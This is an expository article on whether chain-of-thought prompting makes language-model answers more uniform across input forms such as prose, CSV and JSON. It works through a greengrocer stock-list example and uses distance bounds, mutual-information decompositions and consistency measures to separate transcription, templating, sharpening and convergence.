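# Chain-of-thought prompting and uniform answers across input representations: causes, measurement, and what consistency says about reasoning

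## One problem in several forms, and the prompts that ask for steps

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Researchers introduced it to raise accuracy on arithmetic and logic problems, but it may also make answers more consistent. Models often answer the same problem differently depending on whether it is presented as a sentence, a table, computer code or a picture. These answers sometimes become more alike when the prompt asks for steps, especially when it prescribes what the steps are.

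### From a prompt to a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: whole common words, fragments of rarer ones, punctuation marks. For instance, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, split the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." in a way that keeps "beautiful" whole but breaks the name of the Dutch city into "Lei" and "den". The list of possible tokens is finite, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. Given all the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token on the list, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

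P(next token is v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over every token u on the list. A program called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next one.

The decoder can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling is the most obvious reason why one prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, though *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that a run repeats exactly if the random draws and all other conditions stay the same. The paper also calculates that, with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^94 possible continuations of twenty tokens. Neither method checks whether the text is true. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) stresses that a high probability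 means that a text is typical, not that it is correct.

Most of the differences between those continuations are irrelevant for comparing answers. The single word "apples" and a page of working that ends in "apples" are different outputs with the same final answer. So the useful object is the probability of each final answer, whatever text came before it. Write x for the prompt, a for the final answer and r for the trace, meaning the intermediate text that the model writes before its final answer. Then

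P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

with the sum running over every possible trace, including an empty one. The probabilities P(a | x), taken together for all answers, are the model's output distribution. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, build a method on the difference between this distribution and the distribution over whole outputs. An answer can collect a lot of probability from many traces even if no one of them is likely.

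Nobody can add up 10^94 traces, so researchers run the model repeatedly and count the answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used this count to choose an answer, sampling many traces and taking the most common final answer. "Self-consistency" there refers to repeated runs on one prompt, whereas the consistency discussed below is between different forms of one problem.

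### Prompts that ask for steps

In the early 2020s, people usually gave a language model a task by putting a few solved examples, or exemplars, in the prompt before the new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed only the exemplars, adding the intermediate steps to each answer. In the paper's illustration, the exemplar is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the new question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the exemplar gave only the answer, 11, the model answered 27. When the exemplar first worked out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

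Eight hand-written exemplars of this kind more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did not benefit; they produced fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped. When they had two large models write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, accuracy was about the same as without steps, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Steps placed after the answer did no better. Writing only the equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K. The gain in those two models therefore depended on relevant text before the answer.

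Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the exemplars. They put the phrase "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its trace, and then gave it the question and trace again, followed by a second phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". With one of OpenAI's models at the time, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Accuracy fell slightly on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

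Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. Of the sixteen phrases that Kojima and colleagues tried on MultiArith, plain "Let's think" reached 57.5% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. Perhaps the most telling was "Let's count the number of 'a' in the question", which prescribes a definite procedure unrelated to the problem and scored 16.7%, a little below no phrase at all. Kojima and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes rephrased the question without solving it. A transcription is a trace, or part of one, that copies the input into a standard form before any work begins. Transcriptions are central to the line-by-line prompts.

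"Let's think step by step" leaves the choice of steps to the model. The chain-of-thought prompt in *TableMaster* (2025), a work on questions about tables, is equally open: it differs from the direct prompt beside it in little more than having "step by step" where the other has "directly". A templated prompt, by contrast, also fixes what the steps are. A recent specimen comes from *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (2026), which supplies each table as JSON, a notation for structured data. The prompt instructs the model to identify the columns, extract the relevant rows in sequence, go through each relevant row only once, and finish with an answer in a set format. (The similar term "prompt template" has a broader meaning. In the vocabulary that Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, compiled, it covers any prompt text with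 slots for new input, whether or not the text prescribes steps.)

Much of this prompting is now out of date, because developers train reasoning models to write a long trace before answering, without being asked. OpenAI advised against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series reasoning models. According to its *Reasoning best practices*, telling these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and sometimes makes results worse. OpenAI's current guide describes "reasoning tokens" that the model generates before its response and that users cannot see. Users cannot switch them off in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also reason every time, according to *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software.

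Experimenters can no longer turn off the reasoning trace in these models with a setting, so a line-by-line instruction can at most prescribe a procedure for a model that would have written a trace anyway. Some of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, also don't return token probabilities or let users control how random the sampling is, so experimenters have to estimate an output distribution by sampling repeatedly at the provider's settings.

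Older and smaller models don't provide a clean comparison either. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and not to show working "under any circumstances". The models still wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time. Long answers don't always contain reasoning. Under a milder request for only the answer, 44% to 68% of long answers, depending on the benchmark, contained a step toward the solution. Most of the rest only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

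### A stock list in three forms

Suppose a greengrocer has 14 apples, 9 pears and 11 plums, and the question is which item is most plentiful. The facts can go into the prompt as a sentence:

```
The shop has 14 apples, 9 pears and 11 plums in stock.
```

or as CSV, a plain-text table with commas between the columns:

```
item,count
apples,14
pears,9
plums,11
```

or as JSON:

```
[
  {"item": "apples", "count": 14},
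  {"item": "pears", "count": 9},
  {"item": "plums", "count": 11}
]
```

Each of these is an input representation, which is a form in which a fixed problem reaches the model. A person recognizes the same stock list in all three, but the model receives three different token sequences. The number 14 comes before "apples" in one and after it in the others, with different punctuation in between. The model's output probabilities are therefore not guaranteed to be the same.

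The next example adds a templated prompt, "Read the input line by line, then answer." The invented traces below show what a model would have to write to follow it.

| Input representation | Trace |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Line 1: 14 apples, 9 pears, 11 plums. The largest count is 14. Answer: apples. |
| CSV | Line 1: column names. Line 2: apples, 14. Line 3: pears, 9. Line 4: plums, 11. The largest count is 14. Answer: apples. |
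| JSON | Line 1: the list opens. Line 2: apples, 14. Line 3: pears, 9. Line 4: plums, 11. Line 5: the list closes. The largest count is 14. Answer: apples. |

The instruction suits CSV and JSON, which put one item on each line. It hardly applies to the sentence, which is a single line, so the model must either split it by item without being told to or copy it more or less whole. Even so, the traces resemble each other far more than the inputs do, and they end identically. Everything before "The largest count" transcribes the input. The model still computes its next token from text that includes the original input, with its quotation marks and brackets.

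### Uniformity, consistency and content sensitivity

Suppose next that the model answers the greengrocer's question directly, without steps, and that many repeated runs give these shares (again invented):

| Input representation | apples | plums | pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CSV | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| JSON | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Uniformity is how similar the output distributions are when only the representation changes. It is a matter of degree, and several distance measures quantify it. In this table it is fairly low. Consistency is giving the same final answer to the same problem in every representation. If we count the most frequent answer as the model's answer, this model is fully consistent, because "apples" leads in all three rows. If we instead take one run per form, the three answers agree only about 42% of the time. A model can also be nearly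 uniform but inconsistent. If it splits 51 to 49 between apples and plums on the CSV and 49 to 51 on the JSON, the distributions are nearly identical, but the most frequent answers differ.

Neither property has anything to do with being right. Take a program that prints "apples" whatever it receives. Its output distributions are identical across the three forms, so its uniformity is perfect, and so is its consistency. On this particular stock list it is even correct every time! What it lacks is content sensitivity, which means changing the answer when the problem changes in a way that changes the right answer. Raise the pears from 9 to 19 and the answer ought to become "pears"; the program goes on printing "apples". (Raising the plums from 11 to 12 should make no difference, and a model whose answer moved would be reacting to the wrong thing.)

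In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrote the numbers in 3,600 word problems in forms such as fractions, percentages and number words, and recorded how often each of five models gave the same answer to every version of a problem and how often it got every version right. The two scores were almost equal, with agreement between 85.1% and 98.1% and correctness between 84.8% and 98.1%. Models agreed on a wrong answer in at most 0.3% of cases. The "apples" program therefore doesn't describe how these models behave on easy arithmetic, where they mostly get the answer right. It does show that a consistency score cannot rule out such behaviour without a check against the right answers on problems whose answers vary.

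### Two questions and two readings

Prompts that ask for steps, and similar prompts, raise two questions. The first is why writing out steps might make a model's answers more alike across representations, and the second is whether that similarity is a sign of reasoning. People who agree that the answers are more alike can still explain the similarity in opposing ways.

On one account, the steps let the model extract the same problem from every form, so the sentence, the CSV and the JSON all become the same three pairs of item and count. *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (2026) tested a prompt based on this principle, which asked models to rewrite problems stated in coordinates or vectors as ordinary Euclidean geometry before solving them. The accuracy gaps between forms shrank substantially for most models, but the small Llama-3.1-8B showed no meaningful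 improvement.

On the other account, the template imposes the same output format whatever the input. It supplies the headings, the order and the closing phrase, and a model that has seen a lot of text with that structure fills in the template. The answers then look alike because they share a format, and their agreement reflects the prompt more than the problem.

*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) counted where the words in traces come from, and its results offer some support to both sides. Structural words tended to match the prompt, while numbers, particularly in arithmetic, more often matched the question. In the greengrocer's case, "Line 2" and "The largest count is" would come from the template, and 14, 9 and 11 from the stock list. The count does not establish whether the final "apples" depends on those numbers or would have appeared after the template wording anyway.

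## How a step-by-step template can make answers alike: the theoretical argument

When a model writes out its steps, its answers to two forms of a problem can differ for two reasons. It may write different traces, or it may write the same trace but reach a different answer because the original input is still in its context. A short derivation uses these two differences to bound how far apart the answers can be. The bound also shows what a templated prompt has to achieve.

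### A limit on the distance between answers

Let x and x′ be two prompts that contain the same problem in different forms, such as the greengrocer's stock list as CSV and as JSON. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the invented example of direct answers, the share for apples was 0.80 with the CSV and 0.55 with the JSON, a difference of 0.25. The differences for plums and pears were 0.20 and 0.05. The distance is half the sum of all three differences, which is 0.25.

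The output distribution is a sum over traces, P(a | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r). Subtract the same sum for x′, then add and subtract the mixed product P(r | x) × P(a | x′, r), which describes a trace written for one form but followed by an answer given with the other form in the context. The difference splits into two sums:

P(a | x) − P(a | x′) = Σ_r [P(r | x) − P(r | x′)] × P(a | x′, r) + Σ_r P(r | x) × [P(a | x, r) − P(a | x′, r)]

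Now take absolute values, add up over all answers and halve. For any trace, the probabilities P(a | x′, r) add up to 1, so they drop out of the first sum. What remains is

TV(answers) ≤ TV(traces) + Σ_r P(r | x) × TV(P(· | x, r), P(· | x′, r))

where the dot stands for the whole distribution over answers. TV(traces) will be called the trace term. It measures how differently the model writes its steps for the two forms. The other part, the look-back term, is the average distance that remains between the answers when the trace is the same and only the input before it changes.

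The argument applies to any two random quantities drawn one after the other, not only to language models. Abate, Redig and Tkachev (2014) proved this general version in *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation*. Their lemma uses the largest remaining distance where the formula above uses the average, although the average appears as a step in their proof. The average is more useful here because, with the largest distance, a single very unusual trace could set the limit.

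The trace term is nearly useless when it compares whole texts. Under greedy decoding the model writes one trace for each form, so the term is 0 if the two traces match exactly and 1 if they don't. The greengrocer's traces for the CSV and the JSON differ only in their line numbers and a remark about brackets, yet they would score 1, and a limit of 1 rules nothing out. We can fix this by replacing each trace with a summary of what matters in it, such as the items and counts it has copied. The same algebra works for the summary, and any effect of the remaining wording moves into the look-back term. A template can therefore make answers alike even when the traces are worded differently, as long as they contain the same facts and the model answers from those facts.

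### Looking back at the original input

The look-back term exists because transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, use a mechanism called attention, which lets each new token draw on every earlier token in the context. A model that has just written "apples, 14; pears, 9; plums, 11" can still attend to the JSON above it. The look-back term ranges from zero, when the model answers only from its copy, to the full 0.25 of the direct answers, when it ignores the copy and the trace has no effect.

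An experimenter can force the term to zero by withholding the original input while the model reasons. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) did this with arithmetic word problems. A first prompt extracts the facts into a numbered block, with entries such as "Price per apple: $2", and a second prompt gives the model only that block and asks it to reason. Two forms of a problem could then lead to different answers only if they produced different blocks. The models tested were Qwen3 reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With blocks prepared by GPT-5 mini, the largest model used about 2,300 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with about 4,400 for an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. It was equally likely with either prompt to get a problem right at least once in five attempts. Only the smallest model did slightly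 worse with the blocks.

Struppek and colleagues also tried two prompts that ask the model to identify the important conditions first but leave the original question in view. Neither made a noticeable difference to accuracy or length. The experiment didn't vary the representation, so it doesn't measure uniformity. It does suggest that hiding the input does little harm when the transcription is good. But with the input hidden, a model that has miscopied a number can't look back and correct it.

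*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) builds the same restriction into training, so the model must answer from its own trace alone. Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1% on the GSM8K word problems and from 36.1% to 79.9% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. On average, accuracy was within about 3 to 4 percentage points of that of a similarly trained model that could still see the question. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompts, however, leave the question in place. Researchers can't derive how much a given model relies on the question, but they can measure it by editing traces or swapping them between models.

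### The stock list in numbers

Suppose that a templated prompt makes the model copy the stock list before answering, and treat plums and pears together as "not apples". The model copies the CSV correctly in 95% of runs and the JSON in 85%. It answers from the copy alone, choosing apples with probability 0.97 after a correct copy and 0.50 after a faulty one. The probabilities of "apples" are then

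CSV: 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.9465

JSON: 0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.8995

The distance has fallen from 0.25 to 0.047. If we summarize each trace only by whether the copy is correct, the trace term is 0.10 and the look-back term is zero, so the result is well within the limit.

The same distance equals (0.95 − 0.85) × (0.97 − 0.50). The first factor is the difference in copying accuracy, and the second is how much the answer depends on the copy. Shrinking either factor makes the answers more alike. Better copying shrinks the first, which is the desirable way to do it. But a model that ignored the stock list, choosing apples with probability 0.97 after both good and bad copies, would have a distance of exactly zero.

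The distance grows if the model looks back at the original input after copying it. Suppose the JSON still affects the answer slightly, so that after a correct copy the model chooses apples with probability 0.92. The overall probability of apples for the JSON input then drops to 0.857, and the distance almost doubles, to 0.0895. The limit is now 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.1475.

Transcription can also make answers less alike. Suppose the second form is a photograph of the list that the model copies correctly only 40% of the time, and the model again answers from the copy alone. "Apples" then gets a probability of 0.688, and the distance from the CSV is 0.2585. If direct answers to those two forms were 0.25 apart, the template would have slightly increased the distance. With these probabilities, the template helps only if the copying accuracies differ by less than about 53 percentage points.

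### Five routes to similar answers

A prompt can make outputs look alike in at least five ways. Two of them are that the model copies the input accurately and that its answer doesn't depend on the copy. The most direct way to distinguish many of these is to change the content of the problem, for instance by raising the number of pears from 9 to 19.

| Route | What the trace does | What happens when the right answer changes |
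|---|---|---|
| Transcription into a common form | Copies every form into the same list | The list changes and the answer follows it |
| A template that fixes the answer | Leads to one answer whatever the input | The answer stays where it was |
| Sharpening | Concentrates probability on the leading answer | The answer changes only if a different one now leads |
| Convergence on the correct answer | Raises accuracy in every form | The answer moves to the new correct one |
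| Shared boilerplate | Puts the same wording around every answer | The wording stays, and the answers do what they would have done without it |

Transcription and convergence predict the same result when the content changes, but not when the model is wrong. A model that copies every form faithfully and then makes the same calculation mistake each time will give the same wrong answer for every form. Convergence on the correct answer produces agreement only where the model is right. Hard problems, which the model often gets wrong, therefore distinguish the two better than easy ones.

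A template that fixes the answer may sound like a caricature, but something close to it occurs in traces. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to act over several turns. Some wrote traces that varied from run to run but had almost nothing to do with the input, which the paper calls template collapse. The usual warning sign is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and it misses this failure. For an input X and a trace R,

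H(R) = I(X; R) + H(R | X)

Here H(R) is the total variety of traces, H(R | X) is the variety among traces for the same input, and I(X; R), the mutual information, is how much a trace reveals about which input it came from. Variety for the same input can stay high while the mutual information falls to zero. To detect this, the researchers computed each trace's probability under every prompt in a batch and checked whether it was highest under the trace's own prompt. In a batch of 64, traces that ignored their input would pass only 1.56% of the time. A related estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

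The cause in that case was training. When all attempts at a prompt earned similar rewards, the task gave little to learn from, and parts of the training objective that treat every input alike took over. A prompt doesn't do that to a model. Still, the decomposition is useful for comparing representations, because an input has both a content and a form, and the mutual information splits accordingly:

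I(X; R) = I(content; R) + I(form; R | content)

In good transcription, the content part is high and the form part is small. In template collapse, both are near zero. A test that only checks whether traces look the same for CSV and JSON measures the form part, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

A template can also restrict the possible answers without choosing one. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* examined the token probabilities at the point where three open-weight models gave their answer. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the five most probable tokens were exactly the five option letters. Restricting the output this way removes stray answers that might differ between input forms, but the model can still choose any of the letters.

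Sharpening is harder to pin down, because probability can concentrate within one trace or across many. The evidence for sharpening within one trace is good. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. In one example the correct measurement was 2 inches, and the model answered 3 both with and without steps. As the trace converged on 3, the model's probability for that answer rose sharply and ended above its level without steps. The researchers call this implicit answer conditioning. By the end, the trace has practically stated the answer, so the model can easily predict it even when it is wrong. Longer traces went with lower confidence on average, so length wasn't the cause.

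*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found the same pattern in text. Reasoning traces were cut off at several points, and the model was told to conclude from each point eight times. The entropy of these eight answers fell as the trace went on, and it ended low whether or not the final answer was correct.

The output distribution can stay spread out even when the model is certain of its answer within each trace. If 55% of traces settle firmly on A and 45% on B, the model looks certain in every trace, but the probability of A across many runs is still 0.55. Consistent with this, Welch and colleagues also found that agreement among ten sampled answers remained a good guide to correctness after the token probabilities had become overconfident. The output distribution sharpens only if a larger share of traces settles on the same answer or the answers are combined by majority vote.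 With two options, a majority vote over 269 samples turns a probability of 0.55 into about 0.95.

Sharpening can make answers more or less uniform, depending on the starting probabilities in the two forms. If A has probability 0.60 in one form and 0.80 in the other, and steps raise these to 0.97 and 0.99, the distance shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02. If A starts at 0.55 and 0.45 and ends at 0.95 and 0.05, the distance grows from 0.10 to 0.90. Complete sharpening makes the distance 0 if both forms have the same most likely answer and 1 if they don't. Mild sharpening can widen the distance even when the most likely answer is the same. For example, cubing the probabilities of two options and rescaling them turns 0.51 and 0.60 into about 0.53 and 0.77. So sharpening alone gives no general reason to expect more uniform answers, since the forms must already favour the same answer.

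When the model can solve a problem, convergence on the correct answer meets that condition. Two distributions that each give the correct answer at least 90% of the time can be at most 0.10 apart, however different the traces are. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) sampled many answers at successive points in a single trace and found that reasoning gradually narrowed them to one answer, which was more often correct.

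In *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model the solved examples in a prompt as evidence about a hidden task, such as doubling a country's telephone code. The examples include the intermediate step that the US has code 1, and from them the model has to work out that "Japan" calls for 81 and then 162. The researchers prove that the error from misidentifying the task falls exponentially with the number of examples. If examples in CSV and in JSON both identify the task, the two answer distributions approach the same target and therefore each other. But the theory also allows intermediate steps to do worse than direct answers when the steps aren't informative enough, and the researchers confirmed this on an artificial task. The theory also assumes that the prompt contains solved examples, which an instruction such as "read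 the input line by line" doesn't provide.

Shared boilerplate makes only the text of responses alike. "The largest count is 14. Answer: apples" and "The largest count is 11. Answer: plums" share most of their words, so a measure of text similarity would rate them as close, even though they give different answers to the greengrocer's question.

### Whether more steps damp the difference

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, argue that chain-of-thought damps changes in the input and that longer traces damp them more. Their theorem represents the question as a vector x, a list of numbers, and reasoning as one function f that the model applies again and again. The first state is h_1 = f(0, x), and each later state is h_k = f(h_(k−1), x), so every step reads the question afresh. A perturbation δ changes the question to x + δ, and ε_K is the resulting change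 in the state after K steps. The main assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which caps how much f can magnify a change:

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

The constant γ applies to changes passed on from the previous step and C to changes in the question. The researchers assume that γ is less than 1. Theorem 1 then states that

‖ε_K‖ ≤ [Aγ^K + (C/(1−γ))(1 − γ^K)] × ‖δ‖

where A is the largest possible ratio of the change after the first step to the perturbation. Wang and colleagues conclude that more steps reduce the effect of a perturbation and that even infinitely many cannot remove it. The 2026 ICLR version of the paper has the same theorem.

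The claim that more steps help doesn't follow from it. Rearranged, the expression in square brackets is

C/(1−γ) + γ^K × [A − C/(1−γ)]

The bound rises with every step. Because γ^K shrinks as K grows, the bound could fall only if A were larger than C/(1−γ). The original and the perturbed question both start from the state 0, so the change after the first step comes from the question alone, and the Lipschitz assumption caps it at C‖δ‖. A is therefore at most C, which is smaller than C/(1−γ) for any γ between 0 and 1. With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, after one step the bound is 1.5 times the size of the perturbation, after two it is 1.75 times, and after three 1.875 times, approaching 2.

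The problem comes from a substitution in the proof in the paper's appendix. Applying the assumption repeatedly gives a term γ^K‖ε_0‖, where ε_0 is the difference between the starting states, but the next line replaces ε_0 with ε_1. Since ε_0 is zero, the term should disappear. Keeping it leaves the theorem's inequality true but looser than necessary. Without it, the bound is C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) times the perturbation, and this also rises with K. The effect of a perturbation might still fall with more steps, but this bound gives no reason to expect it. Nor does the bound prove that some effect always remains, because an upper limit above zero allows an effect of zero.

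The researchers also fitted γ to their data and got values from 0.014 to 0.896, all below 1, as they had assumed. They did not report A or C, which determine whether the bound rises or falls.

The bound does fall if only the first step reads the question and later steps work from the previous state alone. It is then Aγ^(K−1) times the perturbation, which shrinks towards zero as K grows. This resembles the arrangement in *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, where the model no longer sees the original wording, and it agrees with the earlier result that access to the input can keep answers different. The smaller bound isn't obviously an improvement, because it applies to every change in x, including both rewriting the stock list as JSON and raising the pears from 9 to 19. A process that damps all such changes also damps the change in the number of pears, which should alter the answer.

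The experiments in the paper are separate from the theorem and could support its claim even if the proof doesn't. Wang and colleagues ran four models on three sets of problems: the competition mathematics of MATH, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They kept each problem fixed and varied the instructions around it, using between 11 and 29 wordings per combination of model and dataset. Their measure, output fluctuation, is the entropy of the answers divided by its largest possible value, so 0 means that every wording led to the same answer and 1 that all the answers differed. The results on MATH were:

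| Model | Accuracy | Output fluctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.2% | 0.475 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 45.8% | 0.366 |
| Llama-R1-8b | 64.8% | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8b | 77.2% | 0.097 |

The models that write long traces, Llama-R1-8b and Qwen3-8b, fluctuate least, but they are also the most accurate. Higher accuracy alone reduces fluctuation, because a mathematics problem has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. A model that solves a problem under 12 of 13 wordings has a fluctuation of about 0.11, whatever its thirteenth answer is. One that solves it under 2 of 14 can have a fluctuation anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.96, depending on whether its wrong answers agree. The table is therefore what we would expect if models converged on the correct answer, even if the steps did not separately reduce fluctuation.

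Comparing Llama3.1-8b with Llama-R1-8b, the same base model further trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, avoids part of this problem. On GPQA, with the same twelve wordings, the two models had nearly equal accuracy (28.1% and 30.0%), but fluctuation was 0.470 for the original and 0.404 for the reasoning version. This modest difference is in the predicted direction, but it is suggestive at most, because the further training may have changed much besides the length of the traces.

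Wang and colleagues also told the models to reason in exactly K steps, for K from 1 to 16. Fluctuation fell as the number of steps increased, then levelled off. The main graph pools all models and datasets, so if the better models wrote more steps, part of the drop is due to the models themselves. The experiment also had no condition in which models answered directly. Since the rewordings changed only the instructions, it doesn't show what would happen if the problem were presented as a table instead of a sentence.

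### Filling in a template or extracting the problem

Researchers have published two opposed readings of uniform answers, either as the product of a template or as a sign that the model has extracted the same problem from each representation. The two readings are more similar than they sound.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Mind*, divide the text of a solution into template and content. Template tokens, such as "we have two equations", are nearly the same for every problem of a given type, while content tokens, such as numbers and the names of objects, vary. The template guides the content, but replacing the content barely affects the template. The template gives each content slot a role, for example "number of rabbits". The model then fills the slot by what the researchers call pointing, which means finding the matching item in the question and copying it, perhaps with a slight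 change such as a plural ending.

The theory is meant to explain how models can learn to reason at all. A model can't learn every possible text separately because there are far too many. If each type of problem has a fixed template, what the model has to learn grows only in proportion to the number of types and the length of the text. The researchers conclude that a parrot can reason if it learns the structure of language, so they don't regard template-filling as a failure to reason. They limit the claim to structured problems and exclude tasks such as translation and chat.

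On this account, a line-by-line prompt makes traces alike because it supplies the template, and the representation matters only when the model has to find a value in the input. If JSON makes it harder to find the number that belongs to "pears", the traces will differ only at that step. The answer should still depend on the content, since the content fills the template's gaps.

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, start from the meaning of the problem. Two descriptions q_1 and q_2 are symmetric if they have the same underlying structure and values, and a model reasons consistently if its probability of reaching the right answer y is about the same for both. Their formula for that probability is

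P(y | q) = ∫ Π_t P(y_t | y_<t, z, q) × P(z | q) dz

where z is the knowledge that the model extracts from the description and the y_t are its steps. If the model extracts the same z from q_1 and q_2, it has achieved what the researchers call invariant knowledge extraction. This is the favourable reading of uniformity in mathematical form, with z in the place of the transcription. But the description q also appears in the probability of every step. Extracting the same z is therefore not sufficient, for the same reason that the look-back term doesn't vanish after a perfect copy.

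Unlike a transcription, z need not be written down. Yao and colleagues tried to improve it by fine-tuning small models, rather than by prompting, on problems with shuffled sentences and added irrelevant facts. This made the models more robust to reordered questions, whereas training on reordered solutions to unchanged questions brought only minor gains. This is some evidence that the weak point, at least in these small models, was reading the problem rather than the steps that followed.

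For the greengrocer's list, both accounts predict the same answer in every form and a new answer when the pears rise to 19. Their predictions differ when the input doesn't state the needed fact in a form the model can copy. Suppose the CSV lists the pears as "2 dozen". A model that has extracted the quantity converts this to 24 and answers "pears". A model that only fills in the template copies "pears, 2 dozen", picks 14 as the largest number in its list, and answers "apples". It could give that answer just as uniformly in CSV, JSON and prose.

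## Measuring uniformity and the effect of chain-of-thought

Both accounts of uniform answers, the template and the extracted problem, assume that reasoning steps make answers more alike. Testing this requires a measure of how alike the answers are and a comparison condition without steps. Both need careful choice, because a poor choice of either can hide an effect or create one.

### Five measures on one stock list

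In the invented direct answers to the greengrocer's question, the shares for apples, plums and pears were 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 with the sentence, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 with the CSV, and 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 with the JSON. The total variation distance between two forms is the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers. Between the CSV and the JSON it was 0.25, which is the difference in the share for apples.

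Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M(a) = ½[P(a) + Q(a)]:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_a P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ_a Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It compares probabilities by their ratios, so it gives more weight to changes in rare answers than the total variation distance does. For example, it gives more weight to the change in plums, whose probability rises almost fourfold between the sentence and the CSV, from 0.04 to 0.15.

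The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes when only the input's form changes. Like consistency, it depends on whether the model's answer is taken from a single run or is the most frequent answer across several runs.

| Pair of forms | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Flip rate, one run per form | Flip rate, most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and CSV | 0.15 | 0.040 | 0.23 | 0 |
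| CSV and JSON | 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sentence and JSON | 0.40 | 0.172 | 0.46 | 0 |

The sentence and the JSON are furthest apart on both distances. The CSV and the JSON have the highest flip rate for single runs, because the answers to those two forms vary most from run to run even when the form is unchanged. The flip rate for the most frequent answer is zero for every pair, because "apples" is the most frequent answer to every form.

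The other two measures pool the forms. Averaged over all three, apples have a share of 0.767, plums 0.18 and pears 0.053. The share of answers that agree with the majority is therefore 0.767. Normalised entropy, like the "output fluctuation" in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, is the entropy of the pooled answers divided by its largest possible value:

S = −Σ_a p̄(a) ln p̄(a) / ln C

where p̄ is the pooled distribution and C the number of possible answers. For the stock list, S is 0.61. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, use this formula to define a model's sensitivity to the wording of its instructions.

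Pooling the answers mixes variation between forms with variation within each form. A model that gave the shares 0.767, 0.18 and 0.053 in every form would be perfectly uniform, yet it would have the same majority share and entropy as the model above. This hardly affects the results of Errica and colleagues, who set the sampling temperature to zero and so got practically one answer from each of their 30 wordings. When answers are sampled, subtracting the average entropy of the separate forms from the pooled entropy isolates the differences between forms. For the model above, the pooled entropy is 0.965 bits and the average is 0.848 bits, which leaves 0.117 bits. This remainder is the Jensen-Shannon divergence extended to three distributions.

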